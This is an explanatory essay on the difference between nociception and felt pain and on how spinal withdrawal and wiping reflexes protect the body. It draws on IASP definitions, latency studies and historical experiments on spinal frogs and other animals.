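# Withdrawal reflexes and protection without felt pain

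## What is the difference between nociception and pain?

A withdrawal reflex is an involuntary movement that pulls part of the body away from something harmful. The spinal cord circuits that organise it keep working after an injury or operation has disconnected the cord from the brain. This makes the reflex useful for studying how far a body can protect itself without pain, but also confusing, because a leg jerking away from a pin looks the same whether or not it hurts.

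When a hand touches a hot pan, the heat excites nerve endings in the skin, and impulses travel up the arm to the spinal cord. Muscles contract to pull the hand away, and the person feels pain. This involves a nerve signal, a movement and an experience, although everyday speech treats them as one event ("the pain made me pull my hand away"). The three don't always occur together. A cook who carries a scalding dish to the table before letting go has the signal and the experience but holds back the movement. A patient under general anaesthesia has the signal without the experience.

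### The two definitions

Most of the field takes its vocabulary from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose *Pain Terms* (2011) defines nociception as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli". A noxious stimulus is an event that damages tissue or would damage it if it continued. Neurons encode the stimulus by representing its type, location, strength and duration in their firing. The first to do this are sensory neurons called nociceptors. They have high thresholds, so a hot pan makes them fire but a warm mug mostly does not. IASP lists the withdrawal reflex and a rise in blood pressure among the possible consequences of nociception, and adds, "Pain sensation is not necessarily implied."

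IASP defines pain separately, and it revised that definition in 2020 after a task force had worked on it for two years. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". The word "experience" is important because it means that a subject must feel something, and neither nerve activity nor limb movement amounts to that.

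IASP states in a note, "Pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons." In its 1979 note, IASP had flatly denied that activity in nociceptive pathways is pain, and in a 2019 draft it had denied that pain could be "reduced to" activity in sensory pathways. Commenters objected that patterns of brain activity might predict pain better than nociceptive input does, and the task force settled on a claim about inference from sensory neurons. The current note therefore leaves open what pain ultimately is, but rules out concluding that something hurt solely because nociceptors fired.

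Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* gives the example of a patient under general anaesthesia whose heart rate and blood pressure rise when the surgeon cuts. *Alcohol use and the pain system* adds coughing, which nociceptors drive but which usually doesn't hurt, and *Pain Perception and Modulation* mentions protective shifts of posture that people make without noticing. UCSF also describes patients who feel pain after a stroke without any nociception.

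Whether pain can occur without nociception is disputed. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, argue that it cannot, and they cite a review that found no convincing demonstration of it. Their argument relies partly on a broader definition of nociception, which would cover the activation of an apparatus that includes parts of the immune system as well as nerves. But they accept that nociception can occur without pain, and the study of withdrawal reflexes depends only on that.

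A withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of pain. Le Bars, Gozariu and Cadden (2001), in *Animal models of nociception*, warn that an animal can respond to a nociceptive stimulus without any sensation. The National Academies' *Mechanisms of Pain*, a chapter of a guide to pain in laboratory animals, applies this to the standard tests. A test in which a rat flicks its tail away from a heat source mainly measures nociception. A test in which the rat presses a bar to escape the heat also bears on pain, because that response presumably involves the brain. According to IASP's notes, however, an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or any other animal.

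### Sherrington's word

The distinction is much older than IASP. The English physiologist Charles Sherrington drew it in lectures he published in 1906, and the vocabulary comes from him. He noted that touch, warmth and cold each have their own kind of stimulus, while skin pain can come from pressure, heat, cold, chemicals or electric current. These share only one feature, which is that they threaten to damage the skin at the strengths that hurt. Sherrington suggested that animals had evolved a sense of injury as such, served by bare nerve endings. A specialised sense organ would have narrowed the range of harmful stimuli the nerve could detect.

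Sherrington named these fibres "noci-ceptive", from the Latin for "to harm", rather than the more obvious "pain-nerves". Much of his evidence came from animals whose spinal cords he had cut. In a dog with a cut cord, pricking the sole of the hind foot with a needle made the leg draw up, while smooth, harmless contact with the same skin made it straighten. The stimuli that would have hurt an intact dog most usually triggered the reflexes that overrode the others. The nerves clearly still had effects in the isolated cord, but nobody could show that those effects involved any sensation. The name "noci-ceptive" classifies the nerves by what excites them, so it doesn't assume sensation as "pain-nerves" would have.

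Sherrington took it as obvious in one passage that a spinal animal feels no pain, but wrote in another that nobody could prove or disprove that mental events accompany its reactions. The term "nociception" applies in either case, which is much of its value. In an intact animal, he called pain "the psychical adjunct of an imperative protective reflex" and guessed that its unpleasantness might serve to fix dangerous events in memory. If he was right, the reflex deals with the present injury, while the feeling helps the animal avoid later ones.

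### From skin to muscle, and up to the brain

The basic circuit is short. A nociceptor serving the hand has its cell body in a small cluster beside the spinal cord. One long branch runs out to the skin and another runs into the cord. Proteins in the ending in the skin turn a stimulus into electrical impulses. One of them, TRPV1, responds to noxious heat, to the acidity of inflamed tissue and to capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot.

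Nociceptors come in two main classes. A-delta fibres have a thin coat of myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds conduction, while C fibres have none and conduct slowly. *The Basis of Pain* (National Research Council, 1992) links A-delta fibres to the pricking sensation that comes first after an injury and C fibres to the burning sensation that follows. Calling either class "pain fibres" is a mistake, both for Sherrington's reason and because some A-delta and C fibres are not nociceptors.

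Inside the spinal cord, the nociceptor ends in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the grey matter, where it connects with interneurons, cells that link one neuron to another. Some of these excite motor neurons towards the front of the cord, whose fibres run out to the muscles and make them contract, moving the hand. How this wiring activates suitable muscles, and how quickly, is more complicated, but the arc itself needs only a nociceptor, interneurons, a motor neuron and muscle.

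Other neurons in the dorsal horn send their fibres up to the brainstem and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cerebral cortex. Some also reach the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, by a more direct route. In an intact person, this ascending branch and the reflex branch are active at the same time. *Mechanisms of Pain* places pain at the far end of the ascending branch, in the networks that join the thalamus and cortex. If that is right, pain accompanies the reflex but is not part of the pathway from the pan through the spinal cord to the muscle, and "the pain made me pull my hand away" would be wrong about the cause of at least the spinal part of the movement.

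The two branches can share input and influence each other. *Fast-conducting mechanonociceptors uniquely engage reflexive and affective pain circuitry* links a single class of fast nociceptors to both reflexes and the emotional side of pain. The brain also sends signals to the spinal cord that strengthen, weaken or suppress reflexes, a process called descending control. According to the National Research Council, electrical stimulation of certain sites in the midbrain and medulla quiets nociceptive neurons in the dorsal horn and inhibits many of the reflexes that noxious stimuli produce. The cook with the scalding dish presumably relies on similar descending control.

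### What makes pain bad

The sensory side of felt pain includes its location, quality and intensity, as in a fierce burning across three fingertips. Felt pain is also unpleasant, which makes it bad to undergo. Someone could in principle be aware of every sensory detail of the burning and not mind it.

Anatomy gives this division some support. The National Research Council traces one route through the ventral posterior thalamus to the primary somatosensory cortex, which maps the body surface, and links this route to the sensory features of a stimulus. Nuclei nearer the midline of the thalamus project widely, including to limbic regions involved in motivation and emotion, and probably contribute more to the unpleasantness. Similarly, in human brain imaging, activity in the somatosensory cortices correlates best with the location and strength of the stimulus, while activity in the anterior cingulate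 and insular cortices correlates with how people feel about it. But the National Academies chapter also says that no single pathway produces the emotional component. It adds that these same regions become active in conditions that plainly aren't painful, so insula activity on a scan doesn't measure how unpleasant someone finds a stimulus.

IASP includes unpleasantness in its definition of pain. According to its 1979 note, a pricking sensation that resembles pain but isn't unpleasant should not be called pain. The 2020 task force at first preferred "aversive". Raja and colleagues explain that "unpleasant" refers to negative feeling, while "aversive" refers to negative feeling that changes what the subject is motivated to do. The task force returned to "unpleasant" after commenters pointed out that athletes often find pain unpleasant but don't avoid it, and that lay readers would struggle with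 "aversive". Sherrington's dog is the opposite case from the athletes, because it withdrew without, as far as anyone can show, feeling anything unpleasant.

Suffering is distinct from both nociception and pain. Cohen and colleagues reserve the word for a person's response to a perceived threat to their integrity and identity. This response may be slight even when the pain is severe, or the reverse.

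### Three places to cut

Physiologists find out which parts of the nervous system a protective response needs by disconnecting some of them and checking whether the response still occurs. Three main preparations recur throughout the literature.

| Preparation | Where the cut lies | Still joined to the limb | Disconnected from the limb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal | Across the spinal cord | The cord below the cut | Brainstem, thalamus and cortex |
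| Decerebrate | Across the upper brainstem | Spinal cord and most or all of the brainstem | Thalamus and cortex |
| Decorticate | Between thalamus and cortex | Spinal cord, brainstem and thalamus | Cortex |

Cutting the spinal cord disconnects the part of the cord below the cut from the brain. If a dog's cord is cut at chest height, its hind legs are spinal, but its brain still controls its forelegs. Likewise, in a person with a complete cord injury, nociceptors in the foot still activate neurons in the cord, but no nerve pathway carries the information to the brain. According to the National Academies chapter, a stimulus there is unlikely to cause pain. There is also no evidence that hormones or anything else in the blood carries the information past the injury.

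Surgeons usually make the decerebrate cut between the superior and inferior colliculi, two pairs of small swellings on the back of the midbrain, though the same chapter also describes a higher cut at the border with the thalamus. The position of the cut determines whether the upper midbrain stays connected to the body or to the forebrain. In a typical modern experiment, *Cerebellar cortical neuron responses evoked from the spinal border cell tract*, the researchers anaesthetised cats, cut between the colliculi and then stopped the anaesthetic. Electrodes on the disconnected cortex recorded slow waves and spindles of the kind normally seen in deep sleep, and the pattern stayed stable during noxious stimulation. These recordings are a check on the forebrain and cannot establish what happens in the brainstem.

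In *Decerebrate mammalian preparations*, which they label a review and opinion, Silverman and colleagues (2005) hold that decerebrate mammals have neither pain nor consciousness. Whether decorticate animals feel pain is more contentious, since some researchers have suggested that the thalamus can process pain without the cortex. For this reason, the few scientists who still use decorticate animals must keep them under general anaesthesia.

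These animals differ from intact ones in more than the loss of feeling. A cut that blocks ascending signals also blocks descending control of reflexes. Because that control is mostly inhibitory, decerebration strengthens nociceptive reflexes, and a vigorous kick in a decerebrate animal may partly result from the loss of inhibition.

### Protection without pain, and enough protection without pain

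Everything so far concerns one claim, that protection can occur without felt pain. This means that a movement can spare tissue even though no unpleasant experience helped cause it. One case is enough to show this. An animal whose spinal cord has been cut and that still pulls its foot off a pin is such a case, provided that the cord below the cut feels nothing.

The claim that protection can be sufficient without felt pain goes much further than the claim that a reflex can occur without it. It means that a body with nociception, reflexes and whatever it can learn would stay about as safe over the years as a body that feels pain. Observing withdrawal reflexes, however many times, could not establish this. Someone who pulls a hand off a hot pan avoids a worse burn, but still has to keep the blister clean, rest the hand while it heals, and treat the pan differently next time.

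## How does the spinal cord pull the right limb in the right direction?

A useful withdrawal reflex moves the injured patch of skin away from the stimulus, and in a standing animal it must also keep the body from falling over. Both functions depend on the interneurons between the nociceptor and the muscle.

### From nociceptor to motor neuron

In *Central role for fast nociceptors in mechanical nocifensive behavior and sensitization*, Chen, Thorell and colleagues (2026) argue that fast nociceptors are central to the response to pinpricks and other mechanical stimuli. The traditional account attributes the fast part of the reflex to A-delta fibres and a slower part to C fibres. The researchers bred mice whose myelinated nociceptors fired in response to light. A 5-millisecond flash on the sole made the paw lift about 21 milliseconds later, and when the light stayed on for a minute, 85% of the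 responses were well-coordinated withdrawals of that one paw. Silencing the same neurons roughly tripled the force needed to make a mouse withdraw, but didn't change how soon the mouse reacted to a hot plate.

Some of these nociceptors conduct faster than A-delta fibres, at the speed of A-beta fibres, the thick myelinated fibres that carry touch. In humans, most myelinated mechanical nociceptors are this fast. Chen and colleagues therefore blocked conduction in the A-beta fibres of 22 volunteers and jabbed the sole of the foot. Jabs that had been just strong enough to trigger the reflex now triggered it in only one person. They also tested a 70-year-old man who has no A-beta fibres from the neck down. His shin muscle showed no reflex even when he rated the pain above 7 out of 10, so his remaining fibres could evidently cause pain without triggering the reflex.

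The human results are weakened by the fact that losing A-beta fibres means losing touch as well as fast nociception. The block also dulled the sense of cold, which A-delta fibres carry. The mouse experiments partly make up for this, because exciting nociceptors was enough to lift the paw, although the team couldn't exclude that the light also excited a few touch fibres. The evidence for the role of the fastest fibres is good for pinpricks but much weaker for burns.

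Inside the cord, the myelinated nociceptors end most densely in the top layers of the dorsal horn and more sparsely in the layers below. Chen and colleagues suggest that the upper endings feed the pathways that make pain unpleasant, while the deeper ones feed the reflex. Interneurons in the deeper layers combine input from many nociceptors and pass it to the motor neurons, usually through other interneurons. The motor neurons for one leg occupy several segments of the cord, so the signal must also spread along it.

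In the classical account, this signal excites the motor neurons of flexors, the muscles that bend the limb, and inhibits those of extensors, the muscles that straighten it. *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change* (Eckert and Riley, 2013) traces this account to work on cats in the 1950s. The inhibition matters because a leg whose flexors and extensors contract equally goes stiff instead of lifting. Nociceptors excite the neurons they contact, so inhibiting the extensors requires separate interneurons.

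When someone treads on a tack and lifts that foot, the other leg has to take the body's weight. Interneurons whose fibres cross the midline of the cord straighten that leg by exciting its extensors and inhibiting its flexors. This is the opposite of the pattern in the lifted leg. Sherrington described this crossed extension together with the flexion reflex in 1910.

In *Identification of a novel spinal nociceptive-motor gate control for Aδ pain stimuli*, Blivis, Haspel and colleagues pricked rats on one paw and filmed their movements with a high-speed camera. After a prick to a hind paw, all four limbs and the head usually moved, and the head and the pricked paw both started moving about 52 milliseconds after the prick. After a prick to a forepaw, the limbs on the other side moved in only 30 to 50% of trials, and in those trials it was mostly just the toes that moved.

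### Adding up the delay

When someone steps on a pin, the tibialis anterior, a muscle that runs down the shin, lifts the front of the foot. The delay before the muscle becomes active is the time the signal takes to reach the spinal cord, pass through it and travel back down to the muscle.

The nerve path from an adult's sole to the lower cord is roughly one metre. Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023), in *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, stimulated the top of the foot and a spot just below the knee, about 40 centimetres higher. The nerve to the tibialis anterior enters the muscle near that upper spot, so the return path from the cord to the muscle is about 60 centimetres. Motor fibres conduct at roughly 50 metres per second. The 5 milliseconds allowed for the cord is a guess.

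The speed of the incoming fibres makes the most difference. *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses* (Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues, 2023) quotes two published estimates for the fibres that trigger the human reflex, 49 and 18.5 metres per second. *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds* (Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues, 2010) reports measured speeds of 13 metres per second for the A-delta fibres that signal painful heat and 0.8 metres per second for the C fibres.

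| Speed of incoming fibre | Sole to cord (1 m) | In the cord | Cord to shin muscle (0.6 m) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 m/s | 20 ms | 5 ms | 12 ms | 37 ms |
| 18.5 m/s | 54 ms | 5 ms | 12 ms | 71 ms |
| 13 m/s (A-delta, heat) | 77 ms | 5 ms | 12 ms | 94 ms |
| 0.8 m/s (C, heat) | 1,250 ms | 5 ms | 12 ms | 1,267 ms |

*Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans* (Thorell, Mahns and colleagues, 2024) recorded 198 reflexes in this muscle after electric shocks to the sole. Their latencies, measured from the start of the stimulus, ranged from 65 to 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 91. Chen and colleagues found a median of 94 with mechanical jabs. The A-delta row also comes to 94, which seems to prove that A-delta fibres carry the signal that triggers the reflex.

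The match is partly luck. Each shock in the 2024 study was a train of five pulses spread over 20 milliseconds, and a single pulse didn't trigger the reflex, so the measured delay includes the wait for later pulses. Adding 20 milliseconds brings the 18.5 row to 91 and the 49 row to 57. The other 34 milliseconds could easily be spent in the cord if combining the pulses takes longer than the 5 milliseconds I guessed. The arithmetic rules out C fibres as the source of a reflex at 90 milliseconds but doesn't distinguish A-delta from A-beta fibres. The nerve blocks are better evidence on that.

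Assumptions about latency have also led many researchers to discard responses earlier than about 90 milliseconds, on the theory that these were reflexes to touch. When Thorell and colleagues reexamined recordings from 40 women for their 2023 paper, half of the 382 painful reflexes came before that cutoff, and the women had rated them just as painful as the later ones.

Heat triggers withdrawal more slowly than a jab does. In the rats that Blivis and colleagues filmed, the hind paw moved about 50 milliseconds after a pinprick but about 180 milliseconds after a laser pulse. Franz and colleagues applied laser pulses to the soles of people with spinal cord injuries and found two clusters of reflexes, at about 187 and 1,460 milliseconds. The timing of the later cluster fits C fibres, so these fibres can trigger withdrawal from heat, even though they didn't preserve the reflex to jabs in the man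 without A-beta fibres.

### Does the hand move before it hurts?

Nobody can measure the onset of a feeling directly from a nerve, so researchers usually ask people to react as soon as they feel pain. The reaction time sets an upper limit on when the pain began, since the pain must come before the reaction.

With heat there is a further problem, because the skin takes time to warm up. Plaghki and colleagues solved this by varying the power of a laser while an infrared camera filmed the skin. Under a steady beam, skin temperature rises with the square root of time, so a person's reaction time *t* is

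*t* = *L* + (*T*ₚ − *T*₀)² / *a*²

where *T*₀ is the starting temperature, *T*ₚ the temperature at which pain is triggered, and *a* the rate of heating. Plotting *t* against 1/*a*² gives a straight line. Where it meets the vertical axis, the heating would be instantaneous, and what remains is *L*, the time taken by nerve conduction, the decision to respond and the movement. For the foot, *L* was about 409 milliseconds when A-delta fibres triggered the pain and 1,918 when C fibres did. For the hand, the figures were 263 and 1,255.

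These delays correspond to the pricking "first pain" and the burning "second pain". In the foot example, the A-delta signal takes 77 milliseconds to reach the cord and some tens of milliseconds more to reach the brain, so first pain from heat probably starts between about 100 and 400 milliseconds. Second pain probably starts between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds. Brain recordings are compatible with these estimates. In *Assessment of C Fibers Evoked Potentials in Healthy Subjects*, laser pulses to the foot produced a large brain response at 312 to 609 milliseconds through A-delta fibres and at 1,330 to 1,675 milliseconds through C fibres, although a peak in a brain recording doesn't mark the moment a feeling begins.

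For electric shocks there is a closer comparison. Six people in the 2024 study by Thorell and colleagues pressed a button about 259 milliseconds after a painful shock to the sole, whereas the reflex had a mean latency of 91. Even if deciding and pressing took 100 milliseconds of that, the muscle would have been active first. (The same paper says that the reflex did not occur before pain was felt, but this refers to current: pain needed less of it than the reflex did.)

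Results in the arm are similar. Eckert and Riley shocked the index finger and found activity in a shoulder muscle after about 78 milliseconds and in a forearm muscle after about 86. *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* reports that an early brain response to laser pulses on the hand peaks at about 160 milliseconds. However, one study used shocks and the other used heat, and nociceptors as fast as touch fibres could get a signal to the cortex well before 78 milliseconds. Pain may start later than the signal arrives, so conduction times alone can't show whether the muscle activity or the pain comes first.

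The popular claim that we pull away before we feel pain is well supported if it means that muscles start to act before a person can report pain. It is also well supported for second pain, but only probable for the first moment of first pain. The evidence is weakest for the most common example, the hot pan. Franz and colleagues gave 12 uninjured volunteers heat pulses that the volunteers rated at about 15 out of 100 for pain, and none showed an early reflex. The few responses came after more than a second, and some may have been voluntary. A much hotter surface might well trigger an early reflex, but someone who lets go of a moderately hot pan may be reacting to the pain.

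### Matching muscles to patches of skin

Bending the limb regardless of where the stimulus lands, as in the classical account, would often be a mistake. For example, pulling the front of the foot up lifts a pricked toe off the floor but presses a pricked heel down.

*Spatial encoding in spinal sensorimotor circuits differs in different wild type mice* (Thelin and Schouenborg, 2008) describes a proposal by the Swedish physiologist Jens Schouenborg and his colleagues that the spinal cord contains a set of modules, each controlling one muscle. Each module has its own receptive field, the area of skin from which a stimulus can activate it. Within that field, the strength of each patch of skin's connection to the module is proportional to how effectively the muscle pulls that patch away. When a pin touches the sole, each muscle contracts roughly in proportion to how much it helps, and the combined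 movement takes that patch of skin away from the pin. The cord doesn't need to work out the direction separately because the strengths of the connections already determine it.

To map these fields, Thelin and Schouenborg decerebrated mice, cut their spinal cords and aimed a laser at 16 points on the hind paw while recording from three leg muscles. In two strains, the maps closely resembled those of rats, with the peroneus longus responding most strongly to heat on the outermost toe. Two other strains, both poor at learning mazes, had distorted maps. In one of them, the same muscle responded to heat on the middle toes and the inner side of the sole. Its contraction pushes the inner side towards the stimulus, so the reflex often moved the paw the wrong way. These mice had normal reflex thresholds, which shows that a spinal cord can be normally sensitive to injury and still move the foot in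 the wrong direction. In rats, the map becomes accurate only during the first weeks after birth.

Receptive fields also differ between species, as the account predicts. Cats stand on their toes and rats on the whole sole, so the muscles that extend the toes lift different areas of skin in the two animals and have correspondingly different receptive fields.

Withdrawal reflexes are harder to map in humans, but some results fit the modular account. Frahm, Mørch and colleagues (2013) report in *Activation of peripheral nerve fibers by electrical stimulation* that these reflexes are especially difficult to evoke from the heel, although they found nerve fibres to be equally dense across the sole. A sparse nerve supply therefore doesn't explain the difference, but modules could, because one that lifts the front of the foot ought to be insensitive to the heel.

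Henrich, Frahm and Andersen (2020), in *Spinal spatial integration of nociception and its functional role*, placed five electrodes in a row across the sole and stimulated either one or two at a time. Two stimuli produced a larger reflex in the tibialis anterior than one, 184 microvolts compared with 106. But the reflex shrank as the two stimuli moved farther apart, from 202 microvolts for neighbouring electrodes to 163 for the inner and outer edges of the foot, while pain ratings tended to rise. If the cord only added its inputs, the distance shouldn't have mattered, because each electrode alone produced a reflex of about the same size. Moving away from stimuli at opposite edges requires tilting the foot in opposite directions, so it would make sense for the two inputs to inhibit each other. However, the study recorded only one muscle and couldn't show the tilt.

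Eckert and Riley tested whether the reflex takes account of where the limb is. They shocked the index fingers of ten people at five combinations of elbow and shoulder angles. The timing and size of the muscle responses were about the same in every position. The researchers had expected the pattern of muscle activity to change, because a given muscle moves the hand in a different direction when the arm is bent than when it is straight. The small differences in force at the wrist probably came from the mechanics of the arm. Two hundred practice trials of quickly straightening or bending the arm didn't consistently change the reflex either.

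In these tests the arm pulled roughly back towards the body every time. This is evidence against a reflex that computes the best escape for each posture, but not against modules as such, because a module that responds to the fingertip would produce the same response wherever the fingertip was. Pulling back moves the hand away from a stove in front of you, but it would move the hand towards a hot pipe between your hand and your chest. The tests covered only a small part of the arm's range, and Riley also co-wrote a 2009 abstract titled *Flexion-withdrawal reflexes in the upper-limb adapt to the position of the limb*, so whether the reflex adapts to posture is still an open question.

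The study also found that the biceps and triceps, which oppose each other, were active together. This fits poorly with the simple account in which the reflex excites flexors and inhibits extensors. However, electrodes on the skin may have picked up signals from the neighbouring muscle, and inhibition is hard to detect in a muscle already at rest.

### Steps, postures and hot dishes

In a walking animal, a reflex needs to suit what the leg is doing, because lifting a leg higher is harmless while it swings forward but could cause a fall while it carries the body's weight. In the 1970s, physiologists found that the same stimulus to the top of a cat's paw increased flexion during the swing and extension during the stance, even after they had cut the spinal cord. The circuits that generate stepping alternately favour flexor and extensor pathways, so the effect of a signal from the skin depends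 on when it arrives.

For this reason, *Cutaneous stimulation of discrete regions of the sole during locomotion* sorts the responses of people on a treadmill into 12 phases of the step before averaging them. The shocks weren't noxious, so the experiment concerns skin reflexes in general. Eckert and Riley cite studies in which painful stimuli during arm movements excited or inhibited muscles depending on the phase of the movement.

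Withdrawal also depends on posture. Blivis and colleagues found that rats standing on all fours fully withdrew a pricked hind paw every time, but rats reared up on their hind legs did so in only 67% of trials. With a laser pulse, the rates were 83% on all fours and 49% when reared. Reared rats tended to put their front paws down before moving the hind one. The team attributes the suppression partly to the body's own opioids, but naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, didn't significantly change the share of full withdrawals. The experiment also can't show whether the suppression begins in the brain or in the cord.

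Comparing people with and without spinal cord injuries gives a better idea of what the brain contributes. Franz and colleagues found that late reflexes in the tibialis anterior, the muscle that lifts the foot, were between 11 and 23 times as large in injured people as in uninjured people, depending on where the laser struck. In the injured group, this muscle also contracted together with the calf muscle that pushes the foot down, which didn't happen in the uninjured group. They suggest that without descending inhibition, the receptive fields of opposing muscles expand and overlap. If so, the brain helps keep the withdrawal accurate as well as restrained. However, the spinal cord also rewires itself in the years after an injury, which may explain part of the change.

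The cook with the scalding dish expects the heat, so the brain can make the reflex pathway less excitable beforehand. This could happen at the first synapse. In electron microscope images, Chen and colleagues saw contacts, presumably inhibitory, on the endings of myelinated nociceptors in the cord, where they could weaken the signal before it reaches any interneuron. Meanwhile, voluntary commands keep the gripping muscles contracted. Participants who can predict a stimulus may also suppress the reflex, so Chen and colleagues and the 2024 team both varied the timing of their stimuli.

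The cook also has more time than someone who steps on a pin. A dish usually warms the skin gradually, and C fibres trigger pain at a temperature about 2.6°C lower than A-delta fibres do, so the first pain comes from the slower C fibres. In experiments by Plaghki and colleagues, people took more than a second to pull a hand away from that kind of pain, which is long enough to decide to hold on until the dish is on the table. After an unexpected pinprick, the muscles are already active at about 90 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time to decide.

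## What protective behaviour survives without the brain?

A frog whose spinal cord has no connection to its brain can still pull its leg away from harm. If a scrap of paper soaked in acid sticks to its back, it also brings up a hind foot and wipes the paper off. Animals that keep some of the brainstem can also right themselves, cry out, and hold an injured paw off the ground.

What an animal can still do depends heavily on where the cut is, and early reports were often vague about this. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, notes that the English writer and physiologist George Henry Lewes at first called his frogs "decapitated" without saying which parts of the brain he had destroyed. Other experimenters pithed their frogs, pushing a needle into the skull to destroy the brain, and the result depended on how much of it the needle reached.

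The main parts of a frog's brain that matter here are, from back to front, the medulla oblongata (the lowest part of the brainstem, which joins the spinal cord), the cerebellum, the optic lobes and the cerebral hemispheres. T. H. Huxley, the English biologist, reported in 1870 that a frog can't jump once it has lost its cerebellum and everything in front of it. But according to *Anatomy and Physiology*, a sitting, decapitated frog will bound forwards if someone violently irritates its hind end. Perhaps these frogs had kept more of the brain than the word "decapitated" suggests.

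A behaviour that survives a cut doesn't need anything above the cut, but one that disappears wasn't necessarily organised there, because the cord may only have lost signals that kept its neurons excitable. Reflexes often vanish after an injury to the cord and return later. This temporary loss, called spinal shock, can pass within minutes in a frog but last for weeks in a human, so an experimenter who tests too early will underestimate what the cord can do.

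### The isolated spinal cord

Robert Whytt, an eighteenth-century Edinburgh professor, ran the basic control experiment. He destroyed a frog's spinal cord by pushing a fine needle down the spinal canal, and the frog went limp and stopped reacting (Clarac, 2005, *The History of Reflexes Part 1*). The reactions of a headless frog therefore come from its spinal cord, not from its muscles or the nerves in its legs.

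The physician Gilbert Blane cut the spinal cord in the neck of a kitten a few days old, and its hind legs still drew back from pricks and a hot wire. When he repeated the experiment with a cut between the lumbar vertebrae and the sacrum, the hind legs no longer responded but the tail did, so each stretch of the cord evidently served its own part of the body.

The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published a more surprising result in 1853. Klein describes the version that later textbooks taught:

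1. Hang a brainless frog from a hook and touch its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid.
2. Note which foot it uses to wipe the acid away.
3. Rinse the frog and wait five minutes.
4. Amputate that foot and apply the acid again.

The frog typically wipes with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against any surface within reach. Pflüger apparently beheaded his frogs, while later experimenters usually pithed them. In 1871, William Rutherford reported that the experiment still worked with the cord severed below the medulla, so the spinal cord alone is enough to produce this behaviour.

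The frog didn't have to invent a new movement when it switched feet. Pflüger had noticed that a decapitated frog with both feet intact wiped acid from a spot high on its thigh sometimes with one leg and sometimes with the other, so the amputation took away one of two movements that the cord could already produce. He still concluded that the cord is conscious, because the switch looks like the choice of a new means to the same end.

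Pflüger's laws of reflex action, which Clarac quotes, suggest how the switch to the other leg might happen. A reflex begins on the stimulated side. If it spreads across the cord, it activates the corresponding muscles on the other side, usually more weakly, and it can eventually involve every muscle in the body. If the stump misses the acid, the skin stays irritated, and the continuing signal could build up and spread until the other leg moves. This is a conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by removing the acid just after the stump's first failed wipe and checking whether the other leg still moves.

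Another experiment is harder to explain as the replay of a familiar movement. The experimenter lays a frog on its back, holds one of its legs straight up, and puts acid on that leg. The frog raises its other leg into the same odd position and wipes the acid off, a movement it is unlikely to have practised. Klein reports that this response also survives a cut below the medulla.

To wipe a patch of skin on the leg that acid has irritated, the spinal cord must adjust for the leg's position as well as the patch's location on the skin. Eckert and Riley found no such adjustment for posture in the human arm. The difference may be due to the task, because pulling a limb towards the body usually helps from any starting position, while a wipe will miss if it isn't adjusted for the position of its target.

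#### How accurate is the wipe?

Sergio and Ostry (1993), in *Three-dimensional kinematic analysis of frog hindlimb movement in reflex wiping*, measured the kind of movement that nineteenth-century experimenters had described by eye. They drilled into the spines of seven bullfrogs at the first vertebra, cut the cord completely across, and confirmed the cut under a microscope. The frogs recovered in the cold for a day or two, until they could make the full wiping movement. The researchers then placed a piece of acid-soaked blotting paper, about 2 square millimetres in area, at one of eight positions on the back while cameras tracked infrared lights on the leg.

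The wipe had three phases. The foot first rose over the back and came down near the paper in 250 to 500 milliseconds. In about 80% of wipes, the hip and knee then bent further for 100 to 250 milliseconds. Finally, the leg straightened and swept the paper off in 200 to 300 milliseconds. The tip of the foot moved farther from the paper during the middle phase, although earlier researchers had called this phase "aiming". Sergio and Ostry think it prepares the leg to push with more force.

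The frogs aimed along only one axis. The foot landed nearer the head when the paper was nearer the head, but it didn't shift when the paper was farther out to the side, so the paper met a part of the foot closer to the ankle. A long foot lying across the back will catch the paper anywhere along its length, so the cord doesn't need to adjust for the paper's side-to-side position. This is part of why the frogs nearly always look accurate.

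The spinal cord also uses sensation from the wiping leg to steer the movement, rather than just triggering a fixed sequence of contractions. *Afferent Roles in Hindlimb Wipe-Reflex Trajectories* (2000) studied 45 spinal frogs that used one hind leg to wipe the other. Cutting the dorsal roots that carry sensation from the wiping leg left its muscles connected but deprived the cord of information about the leg's position. The leg then set off in the wrong direction, followed a more curved path and overshot the target.

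Sergio and Ostry also cite work from 1980 in which frogs whose spinal cords had been cut high up removed an irritant from a foreleg even after the experimenters changed the leg's angle to the body. This modern counterpart to the raised hind leg experiment supports the older reports.

Turtles do this too. *Three forms of the scratch reflex in the spinal turtle* describes three scratching movements, each serving a different region of the body. In all three, the hip swings back and forth and the knee straightens to rub the skin. The knee straightens while the hip is forward in one form, while it is moving back in another, and once it is back in the third. The spinal cord thus reaches different regions by changing when the knee straightens relative to the hip's movement.

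### Adding the medulla

In 1846 the physician George Paton made cuts in frogs at a series of stated levels and described one frog for each level. In *On the Perceptive Power of the Spinal Chord*, he argued that the cord can perceive, but his observations are useful whether or not he was right. The lower cuts passed through the medulla, and he located them by the nerves that emerge there.

In one frog, Paton cut at the origin of the trigeminal nerves, which serve the face, and removed everything in front of the cut. The frog's breathing gradually stopped, but frogs can absorb oxygen through their skin, and it survived for several days. It moved only when he irritated it. When he pinched a toe, it pulled the foot away and turned its body in the opposite direction. When he gripped its shoulder with forceps, it pushed them off with a hind foot. It tried to get up when he laid it on its back and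 pinched it.

In another frog the cut was farther back, near the origin of the vagus nerve, and breathing stopped immediately. When Paton held one of its front toes with forceps, the frog tried to pull the foot free, then planted a hind foot against the forceps while twisting away. But on its back it made only small reflex limb movements, and Paton recorded no attempt to turn over.

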